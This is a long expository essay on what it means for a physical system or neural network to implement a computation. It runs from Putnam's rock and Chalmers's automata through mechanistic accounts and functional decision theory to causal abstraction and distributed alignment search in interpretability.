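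Searle argued less formally. He claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word-processing program, because the motion of its molecules was bound to contain some pattern with the same structure as the program. Sprevak notes that a wall typically has more than 10²⁵ atoms, but that a sceptic could still ask Searle to prove that the pattern exists. Putnam's construction meets this demand by giving a method for finding one. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, credits an early version of the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who suggested in the 1970s that a bucket of water sitting in the sun could have the functional organisation of a human being if its states were suitably grouped.

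Ordinary computers rely on groupings like "s₁ or s₃", since many different electrical signals in different places can count as the same state of a program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also doubts that anyone can draw the line between natural and unnatural states objectively enough to reject "s₁ or s₃" as not a real physical state.

If Putnam is right, anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for having a mind must accept that rocks have minds. His claim would also undermine ordinary explanations of what computers do. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it uses selection sort. With a faster method, mergesort, the time would grow only as n log n. If the laptop implements every sorting method at once, the fact that it implements selection sort cannot explain why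 it is slow. Similarly, we can always find a path-finding algorithm that fits the path a robot has taken so far through a maze, but this doesn't let us predict the robot's next turn.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched one run of the automaton rather than the automaton itself. The rule that A leads to B covers what the system would do whenever it was in A, not only what it did between 12:00 and 12:04. If the light on the rock had been slightly different at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state outside all four sets, and Putnam's construction doesn't ensure that it would still have reached B.

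An automaton can also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose Putnam's automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other. A run that starts in A never reaches them, and Putnam's mapping gives the rock no states to match them. Chalmers compares a system that matches only a single run to a videotape of a person's life. The tape might go through the same sequence of states as the person, but it could not respond differently if something else happened.

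Chalmers then showed that a rock needs little help to meet the stricter requirement. It needs a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position it starts in. The automaton with four states then has this mapping:

| | Clock at 1, 3, 5, … | Clock at 2, 4, 6, … |
|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B |
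| Dial at 2 | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the rock alternates between A and B, and the clock makes each transition reliable. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D. Every transition in the automaton's rule therefore holds, including those that never occur. The clock must never run out of new states, because the last one would have no successor. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial, and an attached wristwatch can serve as the clock.

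Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. From any starting state, such an automaton follows a single path that ends in a loop. What people and most useful programs do next depends on the input they receive, so their behaviour branches.

### Adding inputs

Putnam agreed that a rock cannot implement an automaton that needs particular physical inputs and outputs, such as one that accepts coins and dispenses Coke. But he argued that a system implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as the system. If so, a claim about a system's algorithm would add nothing to a description of its behaviour. For example, a network that adds three numbers from the left would also implement the algorithm that adds them from the right.

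Chalmers again objected that the transitions have to hold for inputs the system could have received as well as those it did receive, so a clock that ignores its inputs cannot match an automaton that branches. But he again found a simple addition that meets the requirement, this time an input memory that records every input in order. Each sequence of inputs leaves a different record, so one can pair the record with whatever state the automaton would be in after that sequence. Any states that no sequence reaches can be paired with settings of a dial.

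Chalmers illustrated the result with two programs. One outputs 0 for any number. The other exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Under the definition, the first program also implements the second if it has a dial and an input memory. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but wrote that "it seems that we are stuck with it". He thought that Block's giant table of conversations might also meet the definition for implementing any automaton with the same replies, since the machine's place in the table records everything the judge has typed.

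In 2009 Godfrey-Smith extended this kind of argument to a bucket of water. Schiller explains how the bucket could implement the Coke machine. A customer drops coins into the water, and each coin leaves it in a new physical state. Up to three coins can produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories, counting the one with no coins. The states grouped together as 0 cents include the state before any coins, the state after 5 and then 10 cents, and the state after 10 and then 5. Each coin's ripples disturb the air in a distinctive way, and an output device sorts these disturbances into those that should release a Coke, a Coke with change, or nothing.

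Schiller tries to exclude the bucket with a "swapping constraint", under which two physical states count as the same computational state only if exchanging them would leave the system's organisation intact. Two states of the water in the 0-cent group fail this test, because exchanging them would change the later ripples and require rebuilding the output device. The constraint may be too strict for systems that age. Part of an old brain might do the same job as it did in childhood, yet not work if it were returned to its childhood state while the rest of the brain stayed old.

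### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's solution was to use a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of values, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], one for each part. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the inputs and the current values of all the parts. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must follow these rules for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in the system's normal operation.

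Neural networks and the three-step algorithm for the equality task both fit this format well. In a network, each unit's activation is one part. Interchange interventions, which combine results from different inputs, can test whether a network meets the requirement for that algorithm.

The requirement defeats the simple version of the memory trick. Suppose an automaton has three parts, and each matching region records only its own past values and the inputs. If the next value of S₁ depends on S₂ and S₃, the first region's record is not enough to determine it. To supply the missing information, each region would have to copy the records of all three at every step, which would triple their length. After 100 steps, the records would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. Chalmers argues that any construction of this kind needs similar growth, so no system that could physically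 exist would implement a complex automaton by this trick. He still wanted to exclude imaginary systems that could implement one this way, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open.

Sprevak questions how much the new format adds. One can encode a list of values as a single number by using them as powers of successive primes, so that [1, 2, 1] becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Encoding each state this way gives an ordinary automaton with the same transitions and no parts. Chalmers's defence therefore depends on his requirement that the parts be physically independent. Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same space, and an ordinary computer can move a value around its memory during a calculation. Chalmers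 had acknowledged the memory problem. It is more serious for neural networks, where several results may be spread over the same units.

To show that separate regions are not sufficient, Sprevak divides an object into neighbouring regions and applies Putnam's construction to each one, treating the borders between them as inputs and outputs. This reproduces the transitions of one run. He says it would not be hard to make the transitions hold in unrealised cases too, but he gives no construction. Chalmers's calculation suggests that it would be hard, because each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the others. Sprevak's objection to the necessity of separate regions is more convincing. He suggests defining independence by what the parts represent, while other philosophers appeal to the parts' function in a mechanism.

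Sprevak also doubts that Chalmers's format, the combinatorial-state automaton, can describe every algorithm without losing information. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a separate head, but a combinatorial-state automaton puts both in one list. The list doesn't show how the work is divided between data and control, and two machines that divide it differently may count as using different methods.

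### One circuit, two gates

Even a system with a definite causal structure can implement more than one computation. Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs, where a voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is over 5. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

This is an AND gate if only high voltages count as 1, and an OR gate if middle and high voltages both do. For example, inputs of 1 volt and 8 volts produce an output in the middle range. The inputs count as 0 and 1 on both readings, but the output counts as 0 on the AND reading and 1 on the OR reading. Chalmers's conditions allow both readings, because each applies a single threshold to inputs and outputs and holds for every input the gate could receive.

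Shagrir extends the example to larger circuits by adding a second type of gate, which computes AND on both readings. Four gates in a row, alternating between the two types, compute AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. A circuit with enough such gates could implement two equally complex automata at once. This is much weaker than Putnam's claim, because most physical systems do not have components like these. Chalmers had also accepted that a system can implement several automata, since this does not mean it implements all of them.

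Shagrir worries that a system of this kind might have two minds. Likewise, successfully mapping a network to one algorithm does not rule out mapping it to another. Activations are continuous, like voltages, so a researcher who sorts them into "same" and "different" also has to choose a threshold, and another threshold might support another description.

### Accepting the extra mappings

The philosopher Paul Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements every program. He points out that this leads to absurd conclusions about minds only if implementing the right program is sufficient for having a mind, an assumption he rejects. In his view, scientists choose among the many available mappings by asking which one explains something. A useful mapping for a Coke machine must involve real coins and real cans of Coke, and the internal states it picks out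 must lie on the causal path between them. A useful mapping for a brain should also predict new behaviour and new brain states. Schweizer treats these as requirements on a particular explanation, not on implementation in general.

Curtis-Trudel reaches a similar position from an example by the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards has no number until someone says what to count, because it may be 52 cards or one pack, yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Curtis-Trudel holds that a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups its physical states and gives each group a label. Once the scheme is fixed, we still have to measure a circuit to find out whether it computes AND. Engineers choose their scheme for good reasons, since they design modern chips to hold two stable voltages, one near 0 and one around 2 or 3 volts. For brains,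 the choice should fit the known anatomy and behaviour, although convenience may also play a part.

According to Curtis-Trudel, even Putnam's labelling of the rock allows predictions, for example that a rock now in B will be in A next. But to use the labelling, one must already have recorded or calculated the states the rock passes through. The sets s₁ to s₄ contain only states from those four minutes, so a new state at 12:05 has no label. A labelling is much less likely to fit by accident if someone fixes it on one set of cases and then tests it on others.

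On both Schweizer's and Curtis-Trudel's views, we learn almost nothing from the claim that a network implements addition if no mapping is specified. Anyone who makes the claim has to say which mapping they mean and what they expect it to predict.

### When the mapping does the computing

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations require, suggests judging a mapping by how much computation it takes to construct and apply. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, argues that if the rock implements a program, so does a list of whole numbers. The mapping pairs the program's first step with 1, its second with 2, and so on. Writing it down requires knowing what the program does at each step, so someone must already have carried out the computation elsewhere. The numbers contribute only their order, and the rock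 likewise contributes only the order of its states. By contrast, the rule for reading a calculator's display is the same for every sum, and a person can apply it without already knowing the answer.

Manheim cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discussion of a waterfall that someone interprets as playing chess. If reading a good move from the water takes as much calculation as finding one without it, the waterfall has not helped to find the move.

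The same reasoning applies to Chalmers's input memory. One has to run the prime tester on the recorded inputs to find out which of its states a record corresponds to. If the input is 91, the zero-output program only stores the number, and the person or program applying the mapping discovers that 91 is 7 × 13.

Researchers can make a similar mistake with trained networks. A network's first layer contains the whole input, so a complicated enough rule for reading its activations could compute the carry from the twenty-first column by adding the digits itself, even if the network never adds anything. Under certain assumptions, complicated enough maps can match any network to any algorithm, even when researchers test the match with interventions.

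Readers of Manheim's post objected that the popcorn in one version of the thought experiment would behave the same way whether or not anyone worked out a mapping. The simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exist, so the complexity reply does not refute Putnam's argument as it applies to that account. It does give a reason to add a condition that limits how much computation the mapping may require. In the discussion, Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong, but maintained that walls and rocks do not perform arbitrary computations.

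Manheim also argues that a mapping for every program would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. This argument does not affect Putnam's rock example, because the construction covers a run of fixed length and does not require knowing whether the automaton would ever stop.

The condition on complexity is also hard to apply to small cases. Complexity theory usually compares how the work grows as inputs get longer, so it gives little guidance about an automaton that alternates between A and B for four steps. The condition also gives no way to choose between two simple mappings. For example, Shagrir's circuit can be read as an AND gate if we compare each voltage with 5 volts, or as an OR gate if we compare each with 2.5 volts.

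## Computation as the work of a mechanism

To find out whether a circuit computes AND, an engineer looks at how its parts work together, not at every possible grouping of its physical states. Gualtiero Piccinini bases his definition of computation on this practice. He takes Putnam's argument about rocks to show that implementation requires more than a mapping between physical and abstract states. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to produce outputs from inputs by a general rule. This account excludes the rock because the rock's parts have no such function. It also explains how a computer can make a mistake, if we can say where the computer's functions come from.

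### Mechanisms, vehicles and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives a general version of the account, which covers more than digital computers. A system computes if it meets these conditions:

1. It is a mechanism, meaning a system of organised parts that each have a function and that together give the system its abilities.
2. The mechanism has the function of processing vehicles.
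3. The processing follows a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the vehicles.

Piccinini's blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?* describes a vehicle as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it and leave it. In a digital computer, the vehicles are strings of digits, such as rows of high and low voltages. A pocket calculator's battery, memory and processor all have functions, but only some of these parts handle vehicles.

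The rule can depend on which digits a string contains and their order, but not on what the digits are made of. A rule for alphabetizing words applies equally well to words stored as voltages in a chip or as holes in a punched card. Philosophers call digits used in this way medium-independent. The digestive system is also a mechanism, but it does not compute, because its work depends on the chemistry of food.

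For digital computers, Piccinini adds a condition on how physical states fall into types. In normal operation, a mechanism must respond in the same way to two digits of the same type, despite small differences in voltage, and must be able to respond differently to digits of different types. An AND gate meets this condition even though it outputs 0 whenever its first input is 0, because the second input changes the output when the first is 1.

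An ordinary rock fails these conditions because it is not a mechanism. A rock that someone uses as a paperweight has a function, but that function is not to process vehicles. The account also excludes Chalmers's input memory. Someone can pair its records with the states of a prime tester, but no part of the machine has the function of responding to those states.

### Miscomputation

Piccinini says that a mechanism miscomputes when it is computing a function f on an input i and gives an output other than f(i). One of his examples is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers and goes wrong if a carry arrives too late to affect the next column. Given 0011 and 0001 (3 and 1), the circuit should output 0100 (4), but if the carry from the rightmost column is late, it outputs 0010 (2).

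According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to classify this as a mistake on an account based only on causes. The faulty circuit still follows a definite causal process, so it counts as correctly computing some other function that gives 2 for these inputs. On the mechanistic account, the circuit's function is to add, and it has failed to do so.

This answers Kripke's question about which outputs are breakdowns, but only if we can discover the circuit's function without already knowing which those are. We can consult the design of a manufactured adder. The trained network that drops every carry from the twenty-first column onwards is a harder case, because its hardware works perfectly and nobody designed its steps. To say it miscomputes, we need a reason to think that the network, and not just the chip it runs on, has the function of adding.

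### Matching information

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini define implementation without starting from functions. According to Curtis-Trudel's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, they compare the claim that every system implements every program to the claim that a block of marble already is every sculpture someone could carve from it. Their robust mapping account still relies on mappings from physical states to abstract ones but restricts which mappings count. The main restriction, which they call physical-computational equivalence in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the abstract state it maps onto.

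The bucket of water that sells Coke seems to fail this test. The water's state depends on the order in which the coins were inserted, even when the Coke machine would be at "0 cents" either way, so the water carries more information about the computation's past than the state it is supposed to implement does.

Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how the book ranks computational descriptions of physical systems. A weak description matches only states and transitions, a robust one also matches information, and a strong one also requires that an agent could use the system for the computation. Anderson and Piccinini add that a system fails this last requirement if the people or devices that encode its inputs or read its outputs do part of the computing. This resembles Manheim's complaint that all the computation in Putnam's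 example is in the mapping.

The requirement that information match is hard for neural networks to meet. In the hand-built equality network, two units compare the objects in the first pair. Their activations are (1, 0) when the objects are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) when the objects are 0 and 1. The three-step algorithm records only "different" in both cases, so the activations carry more information about the input than the algorithm's intermediate result does. The sum of the two activations is 1 in both cases, so one could treat the sum as the relevant vehicle. Anderson and Piccinini allow this, since they hold that a feature of a system may matter to one computation the system implements but not to another. The choice is easy to defend here because the later layers use only the sum. In a trained network, a researcher would have to find out which combinations of activations the later layers use.

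Marcin Milkowski defended his own mechanistic account of computation in 2013, but in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* he wonders why Anderson and Piccinini still need mechanisms. He also doubts that medium-independence is special to computation. His example is an explosion of hydrogen and oxygen, which he describes only by the ways its molecules can move, rotate and vibrate. Two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule have 18 of these degrees of freedom, as do the two water molecules they form. Piccinini could answer that an explosion does not have the function of processing vehicles, but then his account would rely more on functions. Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the account fails on both ways of understanding medium-independence.

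Milkowski also suspects that sciences differ in what they mean by computation, and that neuroscientists tie it closely to representation while engineers of real-time control systems do so less. Anderson and Piccinini reply that their criteria are compatible with mechanisms and that mechanists can adopt them. They say their requirement that each value of each variable have its own distinct physical states is essentially mechanistic.

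### Where a trained network's functions come from

Piccinini's 2007 paper stays neutral between theories of function and leaves it to biologists and engineers to identify the functions of hearts and refrigerators. The parts of a trained network are less familiar. Suppose that a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another has developed a unit that activates strongly when the two sentences share most of their words, and that pushes the output towards "follows". The developers did not plan this unit and do not know about it. It helps with most of the training examples, but it pushes the output towards the wrong answer for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", which contain the same words. It is unclear whether the unit is malfunctioning in this case.

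If functions come from the designers' intentions, the network as a whole has the function of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and its answer about the dog and the cat is an error. But the unit has no function, because nobody intended it to do anything in particular. The only inner steps with intended functions are the multiplications and additions the developers programmed, so an account of the network's algorithm based on intended functions would leave out the unit that explains the mistake.

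Functions could instead come from selection. Many philosophers hold that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Training is roughly similar, since the training program adjusted the unit's weights as it did because responding to shared words lowered the loss. This gives the unit a function that nobody intended. However, natural selection favours some organisms over others, whereas training usually adjusts a single network.

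It is also unclear how to describe the selected effect. If the unit's function is to detect shared words, it works perfectly on the dog and the cat. If its function is to help identify sentences that follow, it fails. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) discusses the same difficulty in biology. A heart beats, which moves blood, which delivers oxygen. Garson argued in 2019 that a part's proper function is only its most immediate effect, but Fresco and colleagues reply that biologists routinely attribute functions at several of these levels.

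Selection also makes a unit's function depend on its history. If someone typed in the same weights by chance, the unit would behave identically but have no function. And a unit that lowered the loss early in training might keep its function after it stopped affecting the output.

In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini sketches his own theory, which identifies functions with causal contributions to the goals of organisms and bases them on what a system can do now. For the word-overlap unit, the relevant organisms are the network's users. A researcher could set the unit's activation to zero and count how many answers become wrong. The unit would probably improve accuracy on ordinary sentences, but it would reduce accuracy on sentences written to make word overlap misleading. Whether it has a function could therefore depend on who uses the network and for what. One could avoid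 this dependence by counting contributions to whatever the network outputs, but then the unit would contribute as much to wrong answers as to right ones, and it would never malfunction.

The unit's present contribution to the output is the most useful of these options for finding out which algorithm the network implements, because a researcher can establish it from the network itself. But that contribution does not determine which outputs are mistakes. On Tucker's 2018 account, as Fresco and colleagues describe it, what a system computes depends only on how it actually behaves, while norms from outside may determine what it is supposed to compute. On this view, the unit in the example detects shared words without error, and the network fails at the task its developers set. Fresco and colleagues object that an account without functions again lets too many systems count as computing. This objection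 matters less to people who study a trained network, because they already know it is a computer.

### A gate with three voltages

Mechanists also hope that functions will settle cases in which one system seems to compute several things at once. One such case is Shagrir's three-voltage gate, which gives these outputs:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Middle | Middle |
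| **Middle** | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| **High** | Middle | Middle | High |

The gate computes AND if we group the middle voltage with the low one, and OR if we group it with the high one. If we treat all three voltages as distinct, it computes a three-valued function.

In one version of the example, the gate controls a robot arm. A low output leaves the arm below 45 degrees, a middle output moves it to between 45 and 90 degrees, and a high output moves it further. Shagrir holds that what the output represents determines the computation. The gate computes AND if a middle output means "no movement" and OR if it means "movement". This is a form of the semantic account, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". In the 2022 version, Shagrir accepts that a system can implement an automaton without representing anything, but holds that computation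 requires more than implementation.

Sprevak, who also defends a semantic account, reached a similar result in 2010 using only two voltages. A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1, but OR if high stands for 0. Piccinini replies that swapping the labels makes no difference to how the gate works or what it can do, but he accepts that grouping the voltages differently raises a real question.

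His general objection to the semantic account is that computers can process symbols that mean nothing, for instance by putting random strings of letters in alphabetical order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some uses of representations, such as painting a picture, are not computations. A defender of the semantic account may need to say which uses are computations without mentioning meaning. Applying the account to a trained network would also require criteria for when an activation represents something.

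Piccinini chooses between the groupings by looking at how the gate interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as the robot arm. He argues that people usually build computing systems to use every distinction the systems can make, which favours the function with three values. Fresco and colleagues answer that the arithmetic unit of an ordinary processor often has more inputs than a particular task needs. Shagrir objects that the arm's movements can be grouped in two ways, just as the voltages can. If we instead tie the computation to the physical details of the movement, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human.

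Anderson and Piccinini's test also seems to favour the function with three values. On the AND reading, an output of 0 leaves open whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But a low output voltage can only come from two low inputs, so both inputs must have been 0. The voltage therefore carries more information than the 0 it is supposed to implement. The OR reading has the same problem with high voltages.

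Fresco and colleagues propose settling such cases by looking at what the system does in its wider environment, without mentioning representation. They imagine plankton with two light sensors that behave like the gate. The plankton swim upwards if both sensors receive bright light, drift if neither receives any, and otherwise move sideways. If this behaviour evolved because it brings the plankton to food near the surface, only swimming upwards helps, and their visual system computes AND. If it evolved because it disperses them when they are crowded, any movement other than drifting helps, and the system computes OR. The same system might acquire both functions, and would then compute AND in one context and OR in another.

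Fresco and colleagues also consider an objection that is more useful for neural networks. Another component inside the plankton might respond only to certain outputs of the visual system, which would settle the grouping without reference to food or crowding. Suppose that the output of Shagrir's gate, v, goes to a unit that computes max(0, v − 5). With his thresholds of 2.5 and 5 volts, this unit outputs zero for both low and middle voltages, so it uses the gate as AND. A unit that computes max(0, 2.5 − v) outputs zero for both middle and high voltages, so it uses the gate as OR. A network with both units uses the gate in both ways. Researchers can inspect these later weights, so they can often justify a grouping without deciding what the voltages represent. They cannot do this for the network's final output, because it does not feed into a later unit.

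### MacAskill's two calculators

The problem of labels has consequences for functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018. Under this theory, agents should consider what would happen if their decision algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies the theory to a game between two agents who use the same algorithm. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, so under the theory they should cooperate.

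In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if she expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box with a smaller sum. If she predicts by simulating the player, functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares writes that the box is full because the algorithm takes one box. He adds that it would be odd to hold the player responsible for this, since the predictor examined a different instance of the algorithm.

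Functional decision theory needs facts about which systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there are no such facts apart from an interpretation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 2 the foreign calculator shows −4, and for 2 − 6 it shows 4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer and runs a different algorithm. If the calculator's users put the sign on positive numbers instead, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on an arbitrary interpretation of the predictor's simulation.

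But changing the notation does not change how the outputs depend on one another. If both calculators contain the same adding circuit, and the foreign one then reverses the sign, anyone who knows this can work out one display from the other, whatever the minus sign means. The predictor also fills the box after one result of her simulation and leaves it empty after the other. This determines which result corresponds to taking one box, much as a later unit determines how to group the gate's voltages.

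MacAskill's second argument does not depend on notation. Most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the player's algorithm, and the player would then have to consider how the economy would differ if the algorithm gave another output. MacAskill accepts that a convincing account of when two processes run the same algorithm would answer this argument. Anyone who thinks that minds depend on computation also needs such an account, but that does not solve the problem.

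The mechanistic account would exclude the economy, because running the player's algorithm is not its function. But if functions depend on design or selection, the account would also exclude an exact duplicate of the player that arose by chance. The duplicate would make the same choices as the player, so it seems that functional decision theory should take it into account.

Even if everyone agreed on which systems run the same algorithm, applying the theory would still require working out what would happen if a mathematical function had an output it does not have. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no full account of such impossible suppositions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the player could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition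 is not impossible, because some possible agents choose A. It also seems to avoid the question of whether the player and the predictor run the same algorithm, since the prediction only has to depend on what kind of agent the player is.

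## Implementation as matching cause and effect

Chalmers required a system to match an algorithm's transitions even in cases that never arise. Researchers can create many of these cases in a neural network by changing an activation and letting the network continue running. The theory of causal abstraction defines implementation in terms of such experiments. It treats the network and the algorithm as systems of causes and effects. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

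### Causal models and interventions

A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables V and a set of mechanisms F. Each variable has a set of possible values and one mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can compute every value by starting with the variables that depend on nothing and working forwards. We write Run(M) for the resulting list of values.

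The three-step algorithm for the equality task has seven variables. A₁ to A₄ are the four objects. Writing [S] for 1 if the statement S is true and 0 if it is false, the other mechanisms are

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂].

If the input is 1, 1, 1, 0, then B₁ is 1 because the first pair matches, B₂ is 0 because the second does not, and so C is 0, meaning "no". A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the units, and each unit's mechanism is the weighted sum and simple function that produce its activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Turing machines are causal models too, with the tape cells as variables.

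A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants. If we set B₂ to 1 on the input above, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect B₂, and C becomes 1. We write Run(M, i) for the values after an intervention i. An interchange intervention takes its constants from a run on one input, the source, and applies them to a run on another, the base.

### Constructive abstraction

Let L be a causal model of a network and H a causal model of an algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if someone can do the following:

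1. Assign a group of units to each variable of H, with no unit in two groups. Some units may be left over.
2. Give a function for each group that turns its activations into a value of the variable.
3. Show that intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same values as translating the intervention and making it on the algorithm.

Let τ translate a full list of activations into values of H's variables, using the functions from step 2, and let ω translate interventions on whole groups of units into interventions on H. The condition in step 3 is then

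τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate.

In the hand-built equality network, the four input units correspond to A₁ to A₄. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂, the two units in the first hidden layer that compare the first pair, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds in the same way to h₃ and h₄, which compare the second pair. C corresponds to the output unit, and is 1 if the output is not above zero. The four units of the second hidden layer don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

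Take 1, 1, 1, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 0 as the source, and copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base run:

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this change. B₁ is 0 on the source, and setting it to 0 on the base makes it equal to B₂, so C becomes 1. But this test is easy, because the two inputs have the same second pair and the swap recreates the source run. Using 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source gives a harder test. The network outputs "no" for both that source and the base, but copying h₁ and h₂ from the source still changes the base output to "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

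The example depends on the signs of the last weights. The network outputs max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), where a is h₁ + h₂ and b is h₃ + h₄. If the weight on a and b were 0.99 instead of −0.99, the output for 1, 0, 1, 0 would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no". The general formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network also subtracts these terms, so any listing that gives these weights as 0.99 is missing a minus sign.

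The larger network handles three shapes, each encoded as two numbers. With 81 possible inputs, there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the two comparisons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide a program that verifies the match.

They also show that every constructive abstraction ignores some variables, merges others into groups, and treats some different values as the same. The definition therefore allows h₁ and h₂ to carry more information than B₁, as long as the extra information doesn't affect the answer.

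The functions in step 2 do not have to cover activations that no input produces. For example, no input makes both h₁ and h₂ positive. If an experimenter forced both to 1 while the second pair matched, the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, meaning "no". But if we read 1, 1 as "same" because the activations are equal, the algorithm would predict "yes". The function for B₁ therefore has to leave 1, 1 undefined, and the network can implement the algorithm whatever it does in that state.

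### Results spread over several units

Training rarely gives each intermediate result its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a small network that computes AND. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and the two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

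The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, then computes their AND.

Suppose h₁ corresponds to V₁. The base 0, 1 gives activations −0.34 and 0.94, while the source 1, 1 gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying V₁ from the source changes the algorithm's output to 1. Copying h₁ gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs 0.

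The swap fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, and if we plot h₁ and h₂ as a point on a plane, the network has turned the point (x₁, x₂) through 20°. We can turn it back by defining

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

Now y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. If we copy y₁ from the source and convert the result back into activations, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. The total is 1.88, and the network outputs 1, as predicted.

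A reversible function that re-describes activations in this way is called an alignment map, or a translation in Geiger, Harding and Icard's terminology. "Alignment" here is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Because the function is reversible, the new variables describe the network without losing any detail, but setting one of them usually means changing several units together.

The same procedure works for a layer of any size. Let h be the list of the layer's activations and R a rotation. Let P₁ keep the rotated coordinates that stand for the result to be swapped and set the rest to zero, and let P₀ do the opposite. The activations after the swap are

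h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

### Learning the rotation

The AND network's designers knew the angle, but nobody knows in advance which rotation suits a trained network. Earlier researchers tried many groups of units by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead learn the rotation by distributed alignment search, which works much like ordinary training:

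1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of rotated coordinates for each intermediate result.
2. A program picks a base and one or more sources, makes the swap in the algorithm and records the answer.
3. It makes the corresponding swap in the network, using the current rotation.
4. It adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer, then repeats the process with other inputs.

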